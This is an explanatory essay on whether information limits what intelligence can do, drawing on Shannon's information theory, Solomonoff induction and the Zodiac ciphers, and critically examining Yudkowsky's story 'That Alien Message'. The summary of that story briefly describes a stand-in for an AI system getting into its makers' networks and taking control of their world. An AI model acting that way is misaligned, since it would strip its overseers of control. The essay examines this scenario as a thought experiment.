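# Is intelligence limited by the information available to it?

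## The dispute and the measures of information it uses

Statisticians and codebreakers have long asked how far intelligence can make up for missing information, and the question now also comes up in arguments about what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do. The answer varies greatly from task to task. A genius who calls a fair coin before the toss will be right half the time, like anyone else. But a short message in cipher may already contain enough information to determine what it says, so a cleverer reader may decipher it where others have failed.

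Someone who sees which side of a coin faces up before the toss can predict the result very slightly better than someone who does not. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 flips by 48 people. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, so always guessing heads would give a predictor no advantage, but the coins landed on the side they had started from 50.8% of the time. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery had predicted a figure of about 51% in 2007, from the physics of a wobbling coin and a modest number of filmed tosses. A run of 40,000 flips before the 2023 study had left the matter ambiguous. Reasoning can tell a predictor to bet on the starting side, but the predictor still has to see which side that is.

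A real example of the cipher is the 340-symbol message that the Zodiac Killer, a serial murderer in northern California, mailed to a newspaper in November 1969. The FBI failed to read it that winter, and so did amateurs and academics for the next half century. Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke solved it in December 2020, as they describe in *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024). The killer had replaced each letter with one of several symbols and also shuffled the symbols along diagonals, while many earlier solvers had assumed replacement alone. Blake generated a huge number of possible shuffles, and a program looked for the most English-like reading of each. One day into a run of 655,088 shuffles, a result contained the phrases "hope you are" and "trying to catch me". The solvers used the same ciphertext that the newspapers had printed 51 years before, but they had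 a better search method, supported by better software and language statistics.

The same killer also sent a cipher of 13 symbols that supposedly spells his name. People have proposed many thousands of solutions, but nobody can show that any of them is right, because so short a text fits too many names. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Claude Shannon (1949) roughly estimated how much text is needed to settle on one solution for a simpler cipher, in which each letter always stands for the same other letter. A 15-letter cryptogram of this kind usually has many plausible readings, while a 50-letter one usually has only one. The threshold is around 30 letters, below which even an analyst with unlimited time cannot be sure of the message.

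### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about the limits of intelligence tend to mix three claims:

1. The input sets a ceiling on prediction. For any given information there is a best accuracy that a predictor could reach, and no predictor, however capable, can do better on average.
2. Data give diminishing returns. Each further unit of data improves prediction less than the one before.
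3. Thinking gives diminishing returns. Each further unit of reasoning about the same data improves prediction less than the one before.

The claim about a ceiling holds for every task, but it settles very little on its own because the ceiling may be at or near perfect accuracy, as it is for a 50-letter cryptogram. A ceiling also doesn't imply diminishing returns to data. A codebreaker who has only the first 15 letters of the cryptogram has almost no chance of picking the right reading, but another 15 or 20 letters make the chance very good, so for a while later letters help more than earlier ones.

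Data can also give diminishing returns without the error ever reaching a floor. Suppose someone flips a bent coin to estimate how often it lands heads. The typical error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips: about 5 percentage points after 100 flips, 2.5 after 400, and 1.25 after 1,600. Each halving of the error requires four times as many flips, but the error keeps falling toward zero as the flips continue.

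More data can remain useful when more thinking is not, and the reverse can also happen. A person memorising a telephone directory learns as much from the last page as from the first, but cannot work out an unread number by thinking about the pages already read. For a codebreaker trying keys one by one against a long cryptogram, more ciphertext hardly narrows down the possible readings, but the thousandth key is at least as likely to be right as the first.

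Progress from real effort is more uneven than either of these. In 2007, Oranchak built a website where visitors could try out replacements for the Zodiac symbols. It didn't account for shuffling, so its users could not have succeeded however long they worked. Thinking about the 340-symbol message produced almost no visible progress for decades, then nearly all of it within weeks. This is one famous success, so it doesn't show how often hard problems are solved this way.

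The dispute matters to AI forecasters because many of their scenarios assume that a system far more capable than any person would also predict far better than any person, including how people will respond to what it tells them. Where human predictions are already almost as accurate as the available information allows, a more capable system can improve on them only slightly. The returns to data matter separately because they affect how much further AI can improve using the data that exist.

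Both sides of the dispute accept that the available information limits what an intelligence can do, but they disagree about where that limit lies. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that on some tasks people care about, the limit is low even for a mind of arbitrarily high ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, argues that the limit is far above anything humans have extracted from their observations.

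### Measuring information in bits

Measuring any limit that information places on intelligence requires a unit of information. Shannon (1948) supplied one in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* and credited the statistician J. W. Tukey with its name, the bit. A switch with two stable positions stores one bit. Ten such switches have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible settings and store ten bits, so the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities.

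When the possibilities are not equally likely, the measure is the entropy, the average uncertainty about the outcome:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only this formula meets three conditions: it should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and give the same total whether a choice is made in one step or two. He put little weight on the proof and thought the formula's real justification was its usefulness.

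For example, in a place where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster might announce each evening whether it will rain the next day, and be right 80% of the time whether the announcement is rain or no rain. Before the announcement, a listener's uncertainty about the next day's weather is 1 bit. Afterwards, one outcome has a probability of 80% and the other 20%, and the formula gives 0.72 bits. This is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome that remains once a given input is known, however well one uses the input. The difference, 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, is the mutual information between the announcement and the weather, which is the number of bits of uncertainty about one that knowing the other removes.

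A forecaster who is right four times in five removes little more than a quarter of the uncertainty, partly because blind guessing already gets half the days right and partly because the listener does not know which forecasts are wrong. Shannon gave the example of a line that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. Although 990 digits a second arrive correctly, the line conveys only 919 bits of information a second, because the recipient cannot tell which digits are wrong. If the line garbled half of the digits, 500 a second would still arrive correctly by chance, but the line would convey no information.

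He also gave the conditional entropy a practical meaning. If an observer who sees both the original message and the garbled one sends corrections down a second line, that line needs a capacity at least equal to the conditional entropy to correct all the errors. Correcting a long run of the weather announcements would therefore require 0.72 bits per day from another source, however clever the listener was.

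By the same arithmetic, seeing which side of the coin starts facing up removes about 0.00017 bits of uncertainty per flip at the average bias that Bartoš and colleagues measured, so it takes nearly 6,000 flips to gather one bit this way. The bias varied between people, though. One participant's coins landed on the starting side in 60% of 2,800 flips, and at that rate seeing the starting side removes about 0.03 bits per flip, well over a hundred times as much. On the standard physical account, a coin toss follows Newton's laws deterministically, and its apparent randomness comes from small variations in how the thumb launches the coin. Someone who measured the launch precisely enough would have much less than one bit of uncertainty about the result. Conditional entropy is also called irreducible uncertainty, but it is irreducible only for a predictor with a given input, and more input may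 well reduce it.

### Scoring predictions: loss and the Brier score

Counting correct predictions is a crude way to grade a forecaster, because it ignores how confident each prediction was. Two scores that account for confidence recur in this subject. One is loss, which, in the sense used for language models, measures how improbable the predictor thought the actual outcome was. If the predictor gave that outcome a probability p, the loss is log₂(1/p) bits. A listener who hears the announcement of rain and gives rain a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 bits if it stays dry. Since it rains on 80% of such days, the average loss is 0.72 bits.

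That is exactly the conditional entropy, the lowest average loss anyone can reach from the announcement alone. A predictor's average loss is therefore the conditional entropy, which only new input can reduce, plus an excess from the predictor's own mistakes, which better use of the same input can remove.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version doubles these figures, and some publications still use it.) Here is how four listeners would fare on the same announcements:

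| Probability the listener puts on the announced weather | Correct calls | Average loss (bits) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (ignores the announcement) | 50% | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.160 |
| 99% | 80% | 1.34 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 80% | infinite | 0.200 |

The last three listeners are right equally often. But the one who puts 99% on every announcement has a higher loss than the one who ignores them all, because loss penalizes confident errors heavily. The Brier score penalizes them less and ranks that listener above the one who ignores the announcements. Under either score, forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they actually believe.

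A language model is a program that learns to predict text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Its loss is the same quantity as the listener's, averaged over tokens. Researchers often report it in units based on natural logarithms, each equal to 1.44 bits. Loss falls more and more slowly as models train on more text, and it cannot fall below the uncertainty that the preceding text leaves about the next token. Shannon defined the matching limit for letters in 1948, as the uncertainty about the next letter for someone who knows the ones before it. He proved that this uncertainty never rises as the known text gets longer. He estimated that ordinary English is roughly half redundant when its structure over about eight letters is considered, so a letter in context carries around half of the 4.7 bits that a letter drawn at random from the alphabet would. One of his methods was to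 delete letters from a passage and see whether a person could restore them.

### Training data and input in use

An AI system's "input" can mean the data its developers train it on, which for a language model starts with a very large body of text. It can also mean what people give the system when they use it, such as a question, a photograph, a patient's test results or a set of documents.

Codebreakers have long worked with the same division. Shannon described an analyst's knowledge of English as a set of probabilities that the analyst holds before seeing a message and revises using the intercepted text. In the Zodiac work, this knowledge took the form of tables showing how often short sequences of letters occur. After the correct shuffle had turned up, Oranchak ran the first nine rows of the cipher alone through the solving program and got gibberish. When he fixed three phrases from the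 earlier result in place as hints, the program solved the rest of the passage. Oranchak and colleagues later found that the program could solve those nine rows without hints if its tables covered sequences of seven letters or more, so the 153 symbols had contained enough information for a solver with enough knowledge of English.

Prior knowledge can do this only if the text in hand contains information about the answer. Better tables of English will not settle the 13-symbol cipher, and a model that has read everything written about the physics of coin tossing will still put 50% on heads if it can't observe the coin. Sometimes the prior knowledge is missing instead. Shannon gave the example of an intercepted message between Martian invaders, about which an analyst's prior probabilities would be too uncertain to mean anything. So if an AI system lacks the data for a task, the remedy depends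 on whether it lacks prior knowledge or information about the case at hand. More training text might have helped with the nine rows, but predicting the coin toss requires observing the coin, for example with a camera.

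## What a given input can tell any predictor

### The one-bit limit

A yes-or-no observation gives at most 1 bit of information, on average, about anything else. Mutual information is symmetric, so the observation reduces uncertainty about a hypothesis by as much, on average, as knowing the hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the observation's result. That reduction can't exceed 1 bit, because a result with two possible values has at most 1 bit of uncertainty.

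*That Alien Message* states that nobody can expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that hypotheses with a combined probability q predict a yes, and the rest predict a no. A yes then eliminates 1 − q of the probability and a no eliminates q, so the average share eliminated is 2q(1 − q). This reaches its maximum of one half when q is one half. An answer that is 90% predictable eliminates only 18% on average.

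To identify one of N equally likely hypotheses, an observer has to remove log₂ N bits of uncertainty, which takes at least that many yes-or-no observations on average. That is about 30 observations for a billion hypotheses and about 40 for a trillion. So the limit allows very fast learning when each observation splits the remaining possibilities about evenly, but few observations do so in practice.

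The limit is an average, so a lucky answer can exceed it. Lecture slides for *ORIE 4742*, a course on information theory and machine learning, illustrate this with a game in which one player hides a submarine in one of 64 squares and the other fires at one square per turn. Finding the submarine takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A miss on the first shot supplies only 0.02 bits, because it eliminates one square out of 64. After 32 misses the shooter has gathered 1 bit, and after 48 misses 2 bits. In the slides' example, 16 squares are left when the 49th shot hits and supplies the remaining 4 bits. A hit on the first shot would have supplied all 6, but averaged over hits and misses, the first shot supplies about 0.12 bits. A player who could ask questions that halve the remaining squares, such as "Is it in the top half?", would get a full bit from each answer and finish in six questions.

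Noise further increases the number of observations a predictor needs. Yudkowsky's essay *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, on the website Read the Sequences, describes a lottery with 131,115,985 possible combinations, so picking out the winner takes about 27 bits. A black box always beeps for the winning combination, but it also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. Running every combination through the box leaves about 33 million candidates, so 131 million yes-or-no results provide 2 of the 27 bits.

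Each further box adds 2 bits if its errors are independent of the others'. After a combination passes 14 boxes, the odds that it is the winner are only 2 to 1 in favor, and it takes 17 boxes to bring the chance of error below 1%. A player who buys the first combination that sets off ten boxes will probably lose, because around 125 losing combinations set off all ten for each winning one.

### Why processing cannot add information

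Suppose a predictor has an input X and wants to know an outcome Y. The predictor turns X into something else, Z, such as a summary, a calculation or a forecast. The data processing inequality states that Z cannot contain more information about Y than X did:

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I(Y; X) is the mutual information between Y and X. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, proves the inequality by supposing that someone has both X and Z. That person can add up what they know about Y in either order, and the totals must agree:

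I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(Y; Z | X) is the information Z adds about Y for someone who already has X. The predictor computed Z from X alone, so Z adds nothing and this term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, because on average extra knowledge never increases uncertainty. So I(Y; X) is at least as large as I(Y; Z).

Chodrow's running example is a deck of cards with equal numbers of each suit. The suit of a card has an entropy of 2 bits, and learning its color removes one bit. A person who knows the card is red can reason for as long as they like, but hearts and diamonds remain equally likely. Random guesses don't help either if the source of randomness is unrelated to the card.

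What a predictor learned earlier counts as part of its input. A language model computes its answer from its training data, the question and some random numbers, so the training data and the question together set the bound. This is why prior knowledge of English could help solve a cipher without violating the inequality.

The inequality also doesn't account for how much computing it takes to use the information in an input. The Zodiac solvers' program added no information about the killer's words to the 340 symbols, but it made them readable. A mind with unlimited time would have found the original symbols just as useful as the decoded text. A real mind can gain a great deal from processing, but only by getting closer to the limit set by the input.

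### Redundant and irrelevant data

Two copies of a newspaper contain twice as many letters as one but no more news. *That Alien Message* notes that a redundant message cannot convey more than its compressed version. Data irrelevant to a prediction don't improve it at all. In Chodrow's deck, the number on a card is independent of its color, so seeing the number doesn't help a person guess the color, however many cards they see.

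Most large bodies of data contain a good deal of information that helps to predict the future and a good deal that doesn't. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby prove that as an observer keeps watching a process whose statistics stay the same, the useful fraction of the collected information shrinks toward zero. If the process follows a rule with K unknown parameters, the useful part after N observations is roughly (K/2) log₂ N bits, so each doubling of the data adds half a bit per parameter. A bent coin has one unknown parameter, its chance of landing heads. A record of a million flips can therefore take up close to a million bits but contain only about 10 that help to predict later flips, because the rest record the chance outcomes of individual flips.

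Data can also be redundant because they share an error. In April 2021, a survey run through Facebook was asking about 250,000 Americans a week whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine. Harvard (2021) reported that, after correcting for the survey's bias, researchers put its effective sample size at less than 10, meaning that a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been about as accurate. An Axios-Ipsos poll of 1,000 people came close to the official figures. Its organizers had worked to make the sample representative, even lending tablets with internet access to people who were offline. The Facebook respondents differed from the population in similar ways, so recruiting more of them mostly repeated the same error.

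*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching a drifting pattern. Adding more neurons to the analysis gave less and less additional information about the pattern's direction, because the neurons shared some of their noise. The study estimates that tens of thousands of neurons would carry 95% of the information that an unlimited number could.

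A source that predicts nothing by itself can be decisive when combined with another, so an analyst can't dismiss it as irrelevant on that basis alone. For example, if a sender scrambles a message with a random key as long as the message, neither the scrambled text nor the key alone contains any information about the message, but anyone who has both can read all of it.

### Three quantities for any prediction task

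Mutual information measures how much an input can improve a prediction, but not how much of the input a predictor must track to get that improvement. A full description of a task needs three quantities: the irreducible uncertainty, H(Y | X); the mutual information between the input and the outcome, here called the predictable information, E; and the complexity, C, which is the number of bits needed to specify what matters in the input.

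Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, define C by sorting inputs into groups. Two inputs are in the same group if they lead to exactly the same probabilities for the outcome, and C is the entropy of the groups. A predictor that knows only the group can predict as well as one that knows the whole input. E cannot exceed C, because the group contains all of the input's information about the outcome and cannot carry more information than its own entropy. *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence* (2012) traces the ratio of E to C, under the name "efficiency of prediction", to work by Shalizi in 2001.

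An example from online discussions of the framework shows how low the ratio can go. Someone tosses 100 fair coins, and the share of heads becomes the probability that a final, bent coin lands heads. If 53 of the 100 land heads, the bent coin has a 53% chance of heads. A predictor sees all 100 tosses and has to predict the bent coin. The order of the tosses makes no difference, so the inputs fall into 101 groups, one for each possible number of heads. Counts near 50 are much more common than the others, and it takes about 4.37 bits on average to specify which count came up.

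The count is usually close to 50, so the final coin's chance of heads typically differs from one half by only 5 percentage points. For a small difference d, the coin's entropy is about 2.89d² bits below 1 bit, so the predictable information is about 2.89 × 0.05², or 0.007 bits. The version in circulation gives 0.02 bits, which is almost three times too much. The table compares this task with two easier ones.

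| Task | Irreducible uncertainty (bits) | Predictable information, E (bits) | Complexity, C (bits) | E ÷ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suit of a card, from its color | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain tomorrow, from an announcement that is right 80% of the time | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Final coin, from the 100 coins | 0.993 | 0.007 | 4.37 | 0.002 |

C measures how long a description of the relevant facts has to be, and a long description may be easy to obtain. Here a child could obtain it by counting, so a ratio like 0.002 doesn't imply that a task demands great expertise for little benefit. A predictor also doesn't need all 4.37 bits to benefit. Someone who notes only whether most of the coins came up heads keeps about 1 bit and still gets about 63% of the predictable information.

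Another objection is that a capable mind would lose almost nothing here by answering 50% every time. Its average loss would be 1 bit, compared with a best possible loss of 0.993, and it could put the effort into tasks where thinking helps more. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from such a task that intelligence in general brings little benefit. Bialek and colleagues report that a senior colleague drew a similar conclusion from their result and used it to argue for changing fields before becoming too expert.

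The reply doesn't help a person who needs to know how this particular coin will land, since nobody can predict that correctly much more than 50% of the time. But a small amount of information can be worth a lot of money. A bettor who counts the heads and bets on the majority will be right about 54% of the time. At even odds, that is an average profit of 8 cents per dollar staked, from an input that removes less than 1% of the uncertainty.

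### Having a limit and being near it

It can be proved mathematically that every input limits how well any predictor can do. How high that limit is, and how close people already are to it, depends on facts about the task.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala discusses an argument, credited there to Anderson and Lawrence, that more intelligence brings little benefit beyond a certain point because the world is so unpredictable that looking further ahead means evaluating exponentially more possibilities. Sotala agrees that prediction has real limits, but replies that this does not mean humans are near them, or that an AI system would take a long time to go from below human ability to above it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *That Alien Message* by comparison with a supernova, whose power output is limited but still too great for a fireproof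 suit to protect anyone.

Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task that leave little room for improvement on human performance. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, such as playing tic-tac-toe. Others are so hard that even an arbitrarily intelligent system could not do them well. They argue that this is true of making detailed predictions of chaotic systems, in which small measurement errors grow exponentially. They accept that many other tasks leave ample room for improvement.

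A low ceiling on predictive accuracy leaves little room to improve on human forecasters only if they already make reasonable use of what they know. For example, the listener who put 99% on rain after every rain announcement had a higher average loss than the one who ignored the announcements. Where human forecasters are overconfident, a better predictor could beat them by a wide margin just by giving probabilities that reflect how little anyone knows.

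Poor human performance is also hard to interpret. Sotala cites Shanteau's 1992 classification of professions by how well their experts perform. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants are among those who perform well, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers are among those who perform badly. Sotala attributes much of the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same kind of problem every day and soon finds out whether the forecast was right. When experienced practitioners do hardly better than novices, their input may contain little information about the outcome, or they may never have had a fair chance to learn how to use it.

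For some simple tasks, researchers have measured how close people come to the limit by comparing them with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the same image. A person's efficiency is the share of the available information they use. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* cites an experiment in which people reached an efficiency of up to 83%, with a standard error of 15 points, at detecting small differences in contrast. At detecting symmetry, a more complex task, they reached 50%.

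Researchers can calculate the best possible performance in such experiments because they made the images and know exactly how much noise they added. For most tasks outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true probabilities, so the best evidence of room for improvement is a better result from the same input. For half a century, people failed to solve the 340-symbol Zodiac cipher, and their failure looked much the same as it would have if the cipher had contained no message. Its eventual solution showed that earlier solvers had been far below the limit set by the input.

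## The ideal predictor and the story of the alien message

The Zodiac cipher is only one puzzle. Showing that people are far below the limit in nearly everything they learn from observation requires a standard that works for any kind of data. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964. Solomonoff induction is an ideal predictor that considers every explanation a computer program could express and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can run it, but mathematicians can prove how well it would predict.

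### How Solomonoff induction works

Suppose the data arrive as a string of 0s and 1s. The method, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) sets it out, has four steps:

1. Consider every possible source of the data that a program can describe. A source is a rule that gives the probability of each next symbol, given the symbols before it.
2. Give each source a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit of length halves the weight.
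3. After each new symbol, multiply every source's weight by the probability that the source gave to that symbol.
4. Predict the next symbol by averaging the predictions of all the sources in proportion to their current weights.

The starting weights combine two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, so every source starts with some weight. William of Ockham is associated with preferring the simpler explanation, so shorter programs start with more weight.

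An example with only two sources shows how the weights change. One source is a fair coin, with a 10-bit program, and the other is strict alternation (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), with a 20-bit program. The coin starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the alternation. Each symbol that continues the alternation halves that ratio, because the symbol has a probability of 1/2 under the coin and 1 under the alternation. After ten such symbols, one for each extra bit in the alternation's program, the two weights are equal, and the predictor assigns a 75% probability to the pattern continuing. After 20, it assigns 99.95%.

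### The bound on its errors

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total error of this predictor has a limit, even on a sequence that never ends. At each step, take the difference between the probability the predictor gives to a 1 and the probability the true source gives to it, and square it. The expected total of these squares over the whole sequence is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35 K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give the same bound in a form that counts the error on both symbols and is therefore twice as large.

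The proof relies on the true source being one of the sources in the average, with a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ. The predictor therefore gives any string at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true source gives it, so its total loss exceeds that of someone who knows the true source by at most K bits. By a general inequality, the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities at each step is at most 0.35 times the expected excess loss in bits. For example, the listener who ignored the rain announcements said 50% when the right answer was 80%. The squared difference is 0.09, slightly less than 0.35 times the excess loss of 0.28 bits.

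For a source whose shortest program takes 8,000 bits, or 1,000 bytes, the total squared error is at most about 2,770. Over a billion symbols, the typical error is therefore less than 0.2 percentage points. If the source has no randomness, the predictor will guess wrongly at most 8,000 times in total, because each wrong guess adds at least one bit of loss.

The bound is much less useful for short sequences. When a source has no randomness, always answering 50% adds a squared error of 0.25 per symbol, so the total takes about 11,000 symbols to reach the bound of 2,770. Until then, the bound doesn't guarantee that the ideal predictor does better than always answering 50%, though in practice the predictor may learn much sooner. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls Solomonoff's theorem the key justification for using the method on sequences that are both long and of low complexity.

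The theorem assumes that some program can compute the source's probabilities and that the predictor has unlimited computation. The source may include chance events, but the predictor can learn only their probabilities. On a fair coin, it settles on 50% and is still wrong half the time. K also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs the programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that for any string, however complex, someone could design a machine on which that string has a one-bit program. Between two ordinary machines, the values of K differ by no more than the length of a program that translates from one to the other. A 1,000-bit translator would add at most about 350 to the bound. But researchers have not agreed on a standard machine, so the bound for any real source is known only up to such a constant.

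### The story

*That Alien Message* is a short story written to make an argument. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by present standards and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second, timed so that the changes look regular only from Earth. People treat the sequence of brightenings and dimmings as bits.

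The message turns out to be highly redundant. It falls into groups of 32 bits, neighboring groups are similar, and after about five hours it begins to repeat itself approximately. Analysts conclude that it is a grid, 512 groups wide and 256 high. The flickering stops after 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half to arrive and would fill about half a megabyte. Ten years pass before the next grid, and ten more before each one after that. In the story, the grids settle the following:

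| Grid | What the analysts learn |
|---|---|
| First | Two theories survive: the grid is a projection of objects in a space with 3 + 2 dimensions, or it encodes a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by fixed rules) |
| Second | The first 128 bits rule out the leading automaton theories and fit small movements in the five-dimensional space; physicists find elegant but incomplete equations of motion |
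| Third | Information about acceleration forces a major change to those equations |
| Fourth | Very little |
| Fifth to seventh | Nothing new: the grids look almost exactly as expected |

To guard against fitting theories to data they have already seen, the analysts show bright students only the first 32 rows of a grid and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

Millennia later, the grids show the senders trying to teach humanity a word for "rock", and humanity concludes that they are not very bright. People eventually talk their way into access to the senders' networks and take control of their world, which takes half a billion years of human time but only three days of the senders' time. Humanity stands for an AI system and the slow senders for its makers. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently, and that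 a superintelligence would think of general relativity within a few frames of a video of a falling apple.

### Testing the premises

The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The laws of physics are short.
2. Ordinary observations are correlated with those laws.
3. Humans think slowly and miss most of the correlations.
4. So a faster and better reasoner could learn the laws from far less data than humans needed.

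There is good evidence that the laws are short. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) describes the standard model of particle physics as covering all known phenomena except gravity, with about 20 numbers that physicists have to measure because the theory doesn't explain them. Writing 20 numbers to nine digits each takes about 600 bits. The equations take more, and nobody knows the length of the shortest program, but if it were 8,000 bits, a single grid in the story would still have over 500 times as many. Yudkowsky adds that the mathematics is often ready in advance, as when Riemann invented his geometries before Einstein needed them. Short laws don't guarantee a short description of a scene, because a program that reproduces a particular grid also has to specify which objects are in it and where they are.

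Yudkowsky notes that any bit with even the tiniest correlation to some feature of the world provides information about that feature. This premise is true but weak, because it doesn't say how strong the correlations are. Tiny correlations can add up. The starting side of a coin carries 0.00017 bits of information about the toss, and if each bit of a grid independently carried that much about some question, the whole grid would carry about 700 bits. But neighboring groups in the message are nearly copies of each other, so most of its bits are far from independent. And when two theories predict the same grid, no analysis of that grid can choose between them, except by preferring the simpler one.

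People can leave a lot of information unused for a long time. In May 2023 the European Space Agency (ESA) had one of its Mars orbiters transmit a mock alien signal for an art project by Daniela de Paulis. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the message, an image of white dots in five clusters. Nobody decoded the image for about a year, until a father and daughter worked out that it showed five amino acids. They had no more of the signal than everyone else, so the delay came from the thinking required. But they also had a knowledge of chemistry that the signal didn't supply, and a human artist had designed the message.

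The step from these premises to the conclusion is harder to justify, because thinking can compensate for a lack of data only up to a point. In the story, after ten years of work by nearly all the world's best minds, two rival theories of the first grid remain, and the first 128 bits of the second grid decide between them. New data also bring sharply diminishing returns by the fourth grid, while the physics of the senders' universe is still not fully known millennia later. These details are fictional, so they are not evidence about the world, but they show that the story's moral is compatible with a need for particular observations.

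The fictional analysts can also compare the grids with their own universe and draw on centuries of mathematics and physics, all of which is part of their input by the accounting in the previous section. Yudkowsky replies that mathematicians who had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat surface would still have invented vector spaces and projections. This is plausible for mathematics, but less so for judging which equations are elegant enough to be worth trying, because physicists have acquired that judgment from the physics they already know.

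Much of humanity's advantage in the story also comes from speed. Humanity has half a billion years to think in three of the senders' days, so it thinks about 60 billion times as fast as they do. A hundredfold advantage would still be impressive, but a civilization that had it would need about five weeks to do ten years of thinking, so it could not study each frame of a video for a decade before the next one arrived.

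### The cost of locating the observer

Solomonoff induction predicts what an observer sees, so its programs must do more than state the laws of nature. To predict a video of an apple, a program has to pick out a planet, an apple and a camera, and specify how the camera turns light into bits. This part of the description may well be longer than the laws.

Hutter uses an extreme case to show why a theory must include the observer's location. A very short program can write out the counting numbers in binary as an endless string (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). Every finite string appears somewhere in it, including a complete digital record of our universe, so in a sense the program is a perfect theory of everything. But it predicts nothing for someone who doesn't know where in the string to look, and specifying that location takes about as many bits as the record itself. Hutter therefore proposes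 judging a theory by its own length plus the length of the instructions for finding the observer in it. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) states this rule as minimizing the sum of the two lengths.

Specifying the planet's location takes few of these bits. Choosing among eight planets takes 3 bits, and with round figures of a billion stars in a galaxy and a billion galaxies, the star and the galaxy take about 30 bits each, for a total of about 63. Most of the bits go to describing the camera, the file format and the scene. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's claim, one participant guessed that the rules linking physics to a video might take about a megabyte, or 8 million bits. If that guess is right, the error bound would be 2.77 million, and it would take 11 million symbols, or more than two and a half of the story's grids, before the bound guaranteed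 anything better than always answering 50%.

A program could predict a few frames of a falling apple by describing colored patches that move down a screen at increasing speed, without representing a planet, a camera or the law of gravity. It could easily be shorter than a program that includes the real physics, and it would predict the next frame just as well. The ideal predictor would then give most of its weight to the shorter program. Predicting a short record well is therefore weak evidence that a predictor has found the laws behind it.

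Both problems shrink as the record gets longer and more varied. The camera has to be described only once, however many scenes it films. A rule about patches works for apples but needs additions for pendulums, tides and shadows. The program with real physics covers them all with the same laws, so it eventually becomes shorter than the patch rule. A reasoner that already knows about cameras and planets also needs a much shorter description, because it can leave out what it already knows. But it must have learned those things from earlier data. This reply defends the claim that a well-informed system could learn a lot from a few new observations, but abandons the claim that a mind could do so starting from nothing.

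### An ideal that no computer can run

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry it out, even with unlimited time. Critics therefore object that it says little about what a physical machine could do. Its defenders mostly use it as a measure of the limit on performance. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" even though it is uncomputable, and *That Alien Message* cites it only to show how far the limit lies above human performance. Yudkowsky would bet that not even a superintelligence will come close to using its sensory information efficiently, though not at very extreme odds.

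This is a fair defense of the claim that the limit is high. Whether a real machine could get much closer to it than people do depends on how well approximations work, which Li and Teng show differs greatly between the average case and the worst case. They consider a predictor whose total loss, averaged over all sources in proportion to their starting weights, is within η bits of the ideal predictor's. Its extra squared error, averaged the same way, is at most about 0.7η, so on average a nearly ideal predictor does nearly as well as the ideal one. In the worst case, however, the extra error on a single source can be on the order of η × 2ᴷ. The multiplier is about a million at K = 20 and has more than 2,400 digits at K = 8,000.

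To prove this, they take a predictor that copies the ideal one except after a particular opening sequence, when it answers 50% for a very long time. The ideal predictor assigns that opening an extremely low probability, so the flaw hardly affects the copy's average performance. But a source that always starts with that opening triggers the flaw every time. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks overall but poorly on some rare tasks, and they recommend adding more training data from rare but important kinds of task. Their worst case is a predictor deliberately built to fail, so real systems need not be nearly as bad. Still, good average performance offers little reassurance about predicting a message from an unfamiliar universe.

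### Attempts to decode an unknown file

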